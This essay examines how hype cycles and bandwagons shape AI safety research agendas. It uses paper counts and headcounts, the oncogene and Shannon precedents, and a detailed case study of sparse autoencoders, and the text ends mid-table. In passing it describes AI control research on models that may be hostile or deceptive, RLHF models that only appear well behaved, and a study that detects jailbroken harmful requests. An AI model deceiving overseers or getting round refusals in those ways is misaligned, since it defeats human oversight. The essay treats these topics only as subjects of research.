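# How hype cycles steer which AI safety research agendas get pursued

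## What is a research hype cycle, and when does it distort a field?

A research hype cycle begins when attention to a scientific topic and expectations for it grow faster than its results. Disappointment follows, and sometimes recovery. Scientists have complained of such cycles in their own fields since at least the 1950s, and sociologists and business analysts have tried to describe how they work. The worry is that hype draws researchers and money to the wrong problems. This is a current concern in AI safety, where people disagree about which problems most need solving.

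Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, defines AI safety as technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large, unintended bad effects on the world. Researchers divide this work into agendas, each with its own central problem, methods and argument for why success would make AI safer.

Interpretability researchers study a trained model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. They hope this would reveal a plan to deceive even if the model's answers hid it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends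 to do, and developers and governments use them to judge its risks. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design procedures to get useful work from it while catching sabotage. Agent foundations is mathematical work on the nature of goals, agency and reasoning, meant to apply to advanced AI of any design.

These agendas rest on different guesses about AI. Arb Research says RLHF and related methods rely on the assumption that AI will develop fairly smoothly and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Control researchers plan for a model that is already trying to deceive people. Much of their work will be unnecessary if the RLHF assumptions are right, but if those assumptions are wrong, RLHF could produce a model that only looks well behaved. So it matters a good deal how many people work on each agenda, and why.

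The editor of the catalogue's 2023 edition, who signs as Gavin, recalled hearing on joining the field that it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on common problems and methods. Five years later, the active agendas had changed completely. That much turnover could mean that researchers drop bad ideas quickly or that they follow fashion, and readers can't tell which from a list of who works on what.

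### The Gartner curve and its critics

The best-known model of hype comes from business. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, publishes charts that place new technologies along a curve with five phases. A breakthrough or product launch draws attention (the Innovation Trigger). Use and publicity climb to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, where there is more hype than proof. Then excitement fades, early adopters report problems, and the technology drops into the Trough of Disillusionment. It climbs the Slope of Enlightenment as users learn what it is good for, and ends on the Plateau of Productivity. Gartner offers the chart to help clients avoid adopting a technology too early or giving up on it too soon. In August 2024, for example, Gartner (2024) put generative AI past the peak, reasoning that businesses were turning from excitement about the underlying models to uses that would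 earn back their cost. That was a judgement about business expectations, and it gave no indication of how capable the systems would become.

The hype cycle's shape comes from adding two curves, a burst of expectation that rises sharply and then falls, and the S-curve of a maturing technology, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) applies the idea to research, with one curve for the impact of a scientific idea and another, starting later, for the impact of its applications. Its test case is organic light-emitting diodes, where publications and patents fit the model "at least at a qualitative level". This is weak support, since two curves with an adjustable gap between them can fit many histories.

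Scholars who checked Gartner's own charts have criticized its hype cycle approach. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the firm's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's treatment with counts of news articles and search requests. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work quantitatively. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched again for evidence of the cycle and were also critical. The two papers amount to little more than one critique, however, because they share an author, the 46 technologies and the three test cases.

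The Economist's *Free exchange* column reached a similar conclusion by tracing technologies through Gartner's data, extending work that the investor Michael Mullany did in 2016. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement through despondency to wide use. Many spread without these swings, and six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures are rough, but Gartner sells the model, so one would expect its data to favor it.

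The hype cycle is therefore a pattern that sometimes occurs, and it is too unreliable to use for forecasting. The upward slope on the right of the curve does not mean that an out-of-favour research agenda will recover, and a lack of discussion does not mean that the agenda has failed. The cycle is also hard to measure. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have tested the model with real-time data, and that proxies such as web traffic or event attendance often miss what people felt and expected at the time. Counts of scientific papers have the same gap, because they record what researchers worked on but not what they believed about it.

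### How a bandwagon forms

Gartner's curve also leaves out how large numbers of researchers come to take up the same approach. The classic account is the sociologist Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), which drew on interviews and on observation in American laboratories up to 1986. It defined a scientific bandwagon as a state in which many people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. In everyday use the word also implies imitation, with people entering a topic partly because others are, but in Fujimura's account the imitation comes late.

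Until the mid-1970s, the immunologists, hormone specialists, classical geneticists, virologists and others who studied cancer could not test theories of it at the molecular level. Then molecular biologists learned to cut and recombine DNA. This was difficult in 1973 but routine by 1982. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of step-by-step procedures, suppliers sold the enzymes by mail order, and machines took over tasks that had once been enough for a doctoral thesis. Laboratories with no background in molecular biology could now adopt the methods at modest cost.

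Researchers needed a theory to guide their use of the tools, and the oncogene theory provided one. It held that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer, and its proponents presented it as an explanation for cancers from chemicals, radiation, viruses and inheritance alike. Fujimura's main point is that the theory and tools spread together. Laboratories could take a question from the theory (which gene, altered how?) and answer it with the toolkit's routine methods. She calls such problems "doable", meaning that a laboratory could finish them with the staff and equipment it had or could easily get, and that funders and journals would want the work. Oncogene researchers made this easier by giving away their probes, the prepared pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician making and posting them full-time before it handed the job to a national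 repository.

Funding for oncogene research then grew quickly. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that twelvefold rise in projects may be relabelling, because the agency had no oncogene category before 1983 and scientists had good reason to describe existing work in the new terms. But its spending on the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, so most of the growth was probably real.

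People joined the oncogene bandwagon for reasons that made sense in their positions. Tumour virologists had faced years of criticism for producing little of use against human cancer, and oncogenes gave them a way to answer it. The director of the National Cancer Institute found that he could explain oncogenes to Congress, whereas molecular genetics bored its members. A graduate student in immunology switched topics after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." One senior scientist blamed the grant system, saying that new assistant professors need preliminary data fast, so they avoid fundamental problems and make small additions to well-studied areas. Fujimura judged that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because the bandwagon existed.

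That last judgement is hard to verify. Her evidence shows that each wave of entrants left behind cheaper tools, more jobs and more grant money, and responding to those is more sensible than copying other researchers. AI safety also has doable problems. In 2023 Gavin described mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, as an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects. Gavin added, with low confidence, that it probably had enough people by then.

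### Shannon's warning

Claude Shannon started a research bandwagon with his 1948 paper, which founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over imperfect channels. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, describes what followed. In 1953 *Fortune* magazine likened the theory to relativity and quantum mechanics, although Shannon had objected to the draft. Researchers applied the theory to birdsong, and mentioning it became an easy way to get funding. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group for information theory asked in its newsletter whether members should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

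In a one-page 1956 editorial called "The Bandwagon", Shannon wrote that information theory had perhaps been given more importance than its accomplishments justified, and that scientists in other fields were taking it up partly because of the fanfare. "Seldom do more than a few of nature's secrets give way at one time," he wrote. He feared that the field's prosperity would collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words did not solve their problems. He thought some of the applications were promising, but that each would need slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He asked his own colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

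So the harm Shannon had in mind was mostly to the quality of research. The engineer J. R. Pierce partly supports him in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973). He judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work, and that many of the first people to write about it had not really understood it. Those papers appeared at least three years before the *Fortune* article, which suggests that the popular press was not needed to cause the confusion. Pierce still thought that Shannon's original theorems had kept their importance.

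### What counts as distortion

People who complain about hype in research usually run three claims together:

1. Effort has piled up in a few topics.
2. It went there because of attention, and not because of evidence about the value of the work.
3. Some other allocation, available at the time, would have done better.

Hype distorts a field, as the term is used here, only when research is concentrated on one approach, researchers chose it by following the crowd, and it is the wrong approach. A field can be heavily concentrated because one approach has started to work. Researchers who follow the crowd may happen to end up on a good approach. A field can also read its evidence carefully and still back the wrong approach, but that error isn't caused by hype.

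Clustering is the easiest to establish. It requires counts of people, papers and money for each topic over several years, in categories that stay fixed while the labels change. Gavin complained, for example, that people had stretched the term "AI safety" itself because it attracts money and goodwill. Catalogues of this work also tend to undercount early and awkward projects, which a hype cycle might be depriving of people and money. Arb Research admits that its own catalogue mostly captures work on problems one can already write a paper about.

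It is hard to show that attention, rather than evidence, drew researchers to a topic, because a good result produces both. Timing can help separate them. Attention is the likelier cause if researchers arrive after a burst of publicity that brought no new finding, or stay after results have turned bad. Interviews like Fujimura's also help, though people can be wrong about their own motives. Doability is harder to judge, because being able to solve a problem with existing tools is a good reason to work on it only if the solution matters. If it doesn't, researchers are studying the problem because it is easy to study, which is known as the streetlight effect. Telling these cases apart requires a judgment about what the field needs, which counting papers can't provide.

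The claim about a better alternative is the hardest to support, and critics of hype tend to skip it. Fujimura's study does not test it. Oncogene research did crowd out other work. The cancer institute's director said in 1983 that chemotherapy research had shrunk by about 30 percent in six years, which he believed was on scientific grounds. But by the time Fujimura published *Crafting Science*, her later book on the episode, biologists had come to think that these genes do make normal cells cancerous. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* faults the book for describing how some kinds of cancer research became priorities without judging whether they should have.

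The theory's success does not settle that question either. Too many people can work on a topic even when they are right about it, because each extra researcher tends to add less as the topic fills up. The right test is to compare the last oncogene project to get a grant with the chemotherapy project that went unfunded, using what the people deciding could have known at the time. In AI safety, people also disagree about how to measure success, since the outcome everyone cares about, whether very advanced systems turn out to be safe, lies in the future. Researchers have to judge their methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the harder goal. Anyone who says that the field should have spent its effort elsewhere has to name the alternative and defend the proxy that makes it look better.

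## How has attention moved between AI safety agendas?

Researchers publish far more AI safety papers than they did five years ago, but the agendas have grown at different rates. Work on attacking and defending chatbots has grown fastest. Interpretability has grown a lot without increasing its share of the field, and agent foundations has stayed about the same size. RLHF is now a routine part of building commercial AI systems, so it is hard to say whether it should still count as safety research.

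### Counting the papers

Most machine learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free public preprint server. A search of its titles and abstracts for phrases specific to AI safety returns 351 distinct papers for 2021, 890 for 2023 and 3,813 for 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 69 to 657, and the number on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 to 1,777.

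These numbers depend heavily on the search terms. The interpretability figure comes from specific phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoder". Adding the bare word "interpretability" would make it several times larger, because researchers across machine learning use the word, often for work unrelated to AI safety. Keyword searches can also miss work done before an idea got its current name. Hardly any arXiv papers from before 2024 match a search for agent foundations, although people had been working on it for a decade. The counts are therefore better for following one agenda over time than for comparing the sizes of two, and they are only good for following an agenda if its researchers have kept the same vocabulary.

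Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify papers from their titles and abstracts instead. With the whole abstract, a model can usually distinguish alignment with human values from the alignment of two images. They started with 69,290 papers that ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. One model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. Another read the safety and ethics candidates more closely, dropped those that treated the concern as a side issue, and sorted the rest into subfields. This left 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers.

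Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having a model from a different developer relabel samples of the papers. The two models chose the same broad subfield for 85% of papers, far more than chance would produce. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether the safety or ethics concern was central enough to keep a paper, but most papers pass that test, so chance would produce more of that agreement. The share of safety papers in each subfield is therefore somewhat more reliable than the total number of safety papers.

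The table shows both sets of counts. The conference figures for individual agendas are the percentages in *Whose Safety?* multiplied by its yearly totals.

| Papers | Start | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety, arXiv | 351 (2021) | 3,813 | 11-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability, arXiv | 69 (2021) | 657 | 10-fold |
| RLHF and relatives, arXiv | 25 (2021) | 1,777 | 71-fold |
| All safety, ten conferences | 34 (2020) | 1,282 | 38-fold |
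| Interpretability, ten conferences | 19 (2020) | 417 | 22-fold |
| Agent foundations, ten conferences | 6 (2020) | 8 | 1.3-fold |

### Shares and numbers

The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly flat between 2020 and 2025, even though their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 share amounts to six of 34 papers, and the 2025 share to about eight of 1,282. Silva and Oduro found 37 agent foundations papers over the whole period, which leaves 23 for the four years in between, or just under six a year. They also mark the 2020 shares as unstable. With only 34 safety papers that year, one more or one fewer on agent foundations would have moved its share by about three percentage points.

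Agent foundations declined relative to the rest of the field, at least at these conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the conferences nearly tripled in size, from 6,946 papers to 20,160, while the share of papers about agent foundations fell by more than half. Researchers kept publishing a small number of papers on the agenda, but almost none of the thousands of people entering machine learning took it up.

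Interpretability lost share too, falling from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to 417. The arXiv counts are similar, with interpretability papers equal to about 20% of the safety total in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These ratios are rough because the two figures come from separate searches. The lower share and higher number of papers together support neither the complaint that interpretability is taking over AI safety nor the view that it is going out of fashion.

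The number of papers on an agenda is a better guide to crowding than its share of all safety papers. In 2023, when Gavin guessed that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people, arXiv had 125 papers on it for the year. Two years later it had five times as many, and the supply of good problems probably hasn't grown as fast. An agenda's share is more useful for judging how important the field as a whole considers it. Interpretability's share has fallen, even though the number of papers on it has grown.

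Most of the share went to research on attacking, testing and restraining models, which grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about six papers to about 770. This research includes red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness, as well as safeguards, evaluations and training models to behave well. Silva and Oduro connect the shift to the spread of chatbots, and the timing fits. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the number of safety papers at the conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

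That timing doesn't show whether researchers were following publicity or evidence, because ChatGPT brought both. It made AI famous and gave researchers a widely used system with visible faults that they could study from a laptop. Red-teaming is also very doable, in Fujimura's sense of the word, since a student can attack a public model, score the results automatically and have a paper in months. About 94% of the safety papers in the conference sample relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. This pattern could mean that researchers were choosing problems that are easy to measure, but it would also be expected of computer scientists working on computer programs.

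Some of the growth also comes from how safety research is defined. Silva and Oduro count research as safety if it concerns highly capable systems, and few such systems existed in 2020. They classify a paper on tricking an image classifier as reliability research, but a paper on tricking a chatbot as safety research. A researcher who moved from one to the other would be counted as joining the field without having changed methods or motives much. They apply a looser standard to interpretability, counting general insights into how models represent or reason as safety work even if the models are toys. This probably raises interpretability's share in every year.

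### What happened to RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed it as a way to give an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People choose which of two outputs they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The main system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. A later variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons.

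Chatbot developers found that the same procedure made their models better at following instructions. It became a standard step in building commercial language models, so papers on it multiplied. Anyone following the field through landmark events, such as first papers, new institutes and large grants, could easily have missed this growth. The last such event for "reward modelling", the older name for the agenda, was in 2017, so on a timeline the agenda seems to stop just before it succeeded. People who compile timelines tend to record a method's invention and overlook its later widespread use.

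Headcounts show how far RLHF has moved out of the safety field. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, meaning RLHF and similar ways of adjusting a model by its outputs. Most of them work on the AI company teams that turn a raw model into a product. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts the field's organisations and their staff, puts all of technical AI safety at about 600 people. If that total included everyone working on iterative alignment, fewer than 100 people would be left for everything else, yet Arb Research estimates that one branch of interpretability alone has between 100 and 200. The two sources must define the field differently.

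The conference data show the same pattern. Across ten conferences and six years, Silva and Oduro found only 398 papers on training models to behave well, compared with 1,777 arXiv papers on RLHF and related methods in 2025 alone. Part of the gap exists because many arXiv papers never reach these conferences. Another part probably exists because papers on making RLHF cheaper, or better at teaching mathematics, have no safety goal and are therefore classed as general machine learning.

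Safety researchers stopped treating RLHF as their own project because the rest of the industry had taken it up. It never went through a trough, so its history doesn't fit Gartner's hype cycle. It is debatable whether this was a success for safety. Companies now fund the work, so philanthropists don't have to. But companies do so mainly because RLHF makes better products, and a model can be a good product while only appearing to behave well. If nobody regards RLHF as a safety topic any more, fewer people may be checking for this problem.

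RLHF also makes the totals easy to misread. Counting all RLHF papers would suggest that safety researchers had rushed into a single method, when many of the authors were never safety researchers, but counting none would suggest that the agenda had been abandoned.

The opposite happened to agent foundations. Most of the work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that turned to formal mathematics in 2013. In 2024 MIRI shifted its focus from technical research to communications and policy. The agenda's problems were still unsolved, and no company needed the results for a product. A few researchers have continued the work elsewhere, which fits the flat line in the conference data.

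### Counting the people

Papers are a poor measure of effort for agendas whose researchers don't write for conferences. The clearest case is AI control, where Silva and Oduro found two papers in six years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of research from the year to November 2025. Many of these are preprints or posts on research forums, which the conference sample leaves out. It also leaves out workshop papers and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect a lot of evaluation work. Company reports are missing too, and OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into the long reports that accompany its models. The sample also gives each paper only one main subfield, so a control paper about monitoring might count as monitoring.

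In *Whose Safety?*, control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for just 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. Their conclusion is fair for the conferences they studied, but it is much weaker as evidence that few people work on those risks, because the people who do often publish elsewhere.

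Arb Research tries to estimate the number of full-time researchers directly, agenda by agenda:

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by their outputs, as in RLHF | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | over 100 |
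| Red-teaming | Attack models to find faults | over 100 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a deployed model | over 100 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's activity into meaningful parts | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds and machines form concepts | 1–10 |
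| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The ranges are wide, and the reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of them. They also list some people under several agendas, so adding the rows counts those people more than once. The upper estimates for all the interpretability agendas add up to more than 900 people, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the entire technical field at 600.

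The gap between theory and interpretability is too large to be explained by loose estimates. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations, but the eight neighbouring theory agendas that have estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people. The same sum for interpretability is between about 380 and over 900. Even the highest total for theory is only about a fifth of the lowest total for interpretability.

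According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the number of people working full-time on technical safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to about 600. That is roughly 26% a year, close to Arb Research's estimate of 20%. But the number of safety papers on arXiv rose ninefold over the same three years, from 427 to 3,813. The staff of safety organisations can't have become four or five times as productive, even with AI tools, so most of the extra papers probably came from people outside those organisations.

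*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who writes papers with whom, using 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers used only safety vocabulary, 87% appeared on just one paper in the collection. The figure for ethics authors was almost the same, so the pattern isn't peculiar to safety, and many of these authors are presumably students who will write more. Still, the 87% figure suggests that the surge in safety papers owes a lot to people who work on the topic for only one paper. They have less reason than full-time researchers to ask whether it is the right topic, and they can leave quickly if attention moves on.

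Staff numbers grew fastest outside technical research, in policy, governance and advocacy groups, so counts of technical papers miss this growth. These groups went from about 100 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, spread over 45 organisations. Their growth sped up around 2023, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, though a straight line also fits the years since 2010 well.

### Is AI safety itself the bandwagon?

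Some critics think AI safety as a whole is a bandwagon that has pulled attention away from AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and automated decisions that nobody is accountable for. They argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for people AI is already hurting, many of them from groups with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

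Silva and Oduro argue that money and political influence have made safety the main way of judging AI, and that the field's definition of harm leaves out harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers they examined, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

These contrasts result partly from the classification rules, which count research on social bias as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. Silva and Oduro admit this, so they also checked the wording of abstracts separately from the class labels. Among 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others concern side effects of safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.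 This is good evidence that safety researchers are overlooking a problem close to their own work.

The evidence that safety has displaced ethics is weaker. Safety papers did overtake ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, or by 1,255 to 836 without the specialist ethics conferences. But ethics, unlike agent foundations, grew faster than the field around it. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020, while the total number of papers at the conferences not quite tripled. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Ethics did lose some of its share at the machine learning and language conferences, where safety grew most.

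When one field overtook the other also depends on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and explainability, and they count 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers over the whole period. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of those safety papers in their own data, where only 27% counted as safety. Most of the rest were in reliability or general machine learning.

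Co-authorship data count somewhat against the idea that AI safety grew by recruiting established ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the keywords in their papers, then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of their collaborations, 83.1% were between people with the same label. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random, so the two groups are further apart than expected by chance.

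The separation is easy to exaggerate. Just over half of those repeat authors had used keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains linking safety to ethics, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They stress that contact between the fields depends on very few people, but most networks of scientists have a few very well-connected members, and this one would have them whether or not safety and ethics were at odds.

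Co-authorship can't settle the argument about distraction, because the competition may be over students, funders and regulators instead of established researchers. Silva and Oduro offer a different kind of evidence. AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model becomes dangerous in certain ways. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. This shows whose concerns the companies have written down, but not that they would have written down ethics researchers' concerns if the safety movement had never existed. Without that movement, the companies might well have published no frameworks at all.

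## What happened when sparse autoencoders became fashionable?

While mechanistic interpretability was growing fastest, much of the excitement was about sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a small neural network that breaks up a larger network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made SAEs popular in October 2023. In March 2025 a leading team at Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its SAE work. By late 2026 several researchers were arguing that the field could have kept studying neurons, which it had largely abandoned in favour of SAEs.

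### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Each neuron in a language model outputs a number, its activation, for every word or part of a word that the model reads. Early researchers tried to understand models by finding out what makes each neuron fire, meaning output a large number. Some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If most neurons are polysemantic, you can learn little about what a model is doing from which ones are active.

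The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many of them. The activations of 512 neurons can be treated as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and each concept as a direction in that space. Only 512 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly at right angles. These directions interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. If this is right, researchers should study directions instead of individual neurons, and they have to find those directions first.

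Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks that had no superposition. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, the neurons still responded to mixtures. A toy example shows why neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If the neuron comes on for one word, the network gets that word right and has to guess among the other three. If it comes on for two words, the network always has to guess between two. The second arrangement gives a lower average error on the usual training measure (0.7 against 0.8), so training favours it.

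### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the activations of one part of a network, written as a list of numbers x, and tries to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions, which researchers call features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. The SAE's encoder calculates the strengths from x and sets any negative ones to zero. Its decoder multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible:

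‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. People work out what a feature means afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. The training target doesn't measure meaning either, so the method depends on the hope that the sparsest way of rebuilding the activations will also match the network's own concepts.

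Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked closely at one with 4,096. They found features for text such as DNA sequences and legal language, and argued that the typical feature was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They also said they had searched for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, and hadn't found a satisfactory one.

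In May 2024 Anthropic researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using as many as 34 million features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Turning a feature up or down changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the feature's label. The method therefore worked on more than toy models, at least in the sense that it produced features people could recognise and use.

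Expectations had been higher. In its forum announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". Some researchers hoped to achieve "enumerative safety" by listing everything a model represents and checking the list for danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

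SAEs also became easy to work on. DeepMind released a set of them for its open Gemma models, so researchers could study features without paying to train their own. A website called Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features activate. The oncogene laboratories had done much the same when they mailed free probes to other researchers.

### Tests against simpler methods

For more than a year, SAE researchers mostly competed to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, though it was hard to say what a better score meant. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction at just one layer usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual scores hid this because they gave every step of improvement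 equal weight, although the last steps required the most computing power. Bushnaq's figure was an extrapolation, and other researchers replied that converting prediction quality into computing power is difficult to do well, but the post was a clear public warning.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), the DeepMind team, asked instead whether SAEs helped with a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They chose detecting when a chatbot user is asking for help to do harm. A request counted as harmful even if the user had disguised it with a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's refusals) and the model had complied.

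The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from a model's activations. The team compared linear probes with probes that used only one or a few SAE features. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, because those probes can use everything in the activations. But a linear probe can also learn accidental patterns in its examples, so the team thought the SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

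They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, adding new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chatbot conversation. Retraining them on some helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe.

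The task turned out to be too easy to show an advantage for SAEs, since nothing can do much better than 0.999, but the SAEs could have matched that score and didn't. Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, and the team thought a real breakthrough shouldn't have been so hard to find uses for. They moved to other topics and speculated that interpretability researchers had invested somewhat too much in SAEs.

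Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on harder problems, with training data that was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods gave no consistent improvement. This test was broader than DeepMind's but not fully independent of it, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

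A second group of tests checked whether the usual signs of a good SAE meant anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the learned parameters of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting networks, which had learned nothing. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to use it to identify the words that activated the feature. In the largest network, with 6.9 billion parameters, the explanations worked about as well for the random version as for the trained one, although the gap was larger in smaller networks.

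A random network still passes along patterns in the text it receives, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained networks became less tied to single words in the deeper layers, while those from random networks did not. Their result therefore counts against the scoring method more than against SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that other methods, including probes, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs that a dead salmon was responding to human emotions.

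In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations that they built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design, TopK, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another design found three of the 3,200. SAEs can therefore find the right features under some conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they have.

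They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAE's own parameters at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Measure | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
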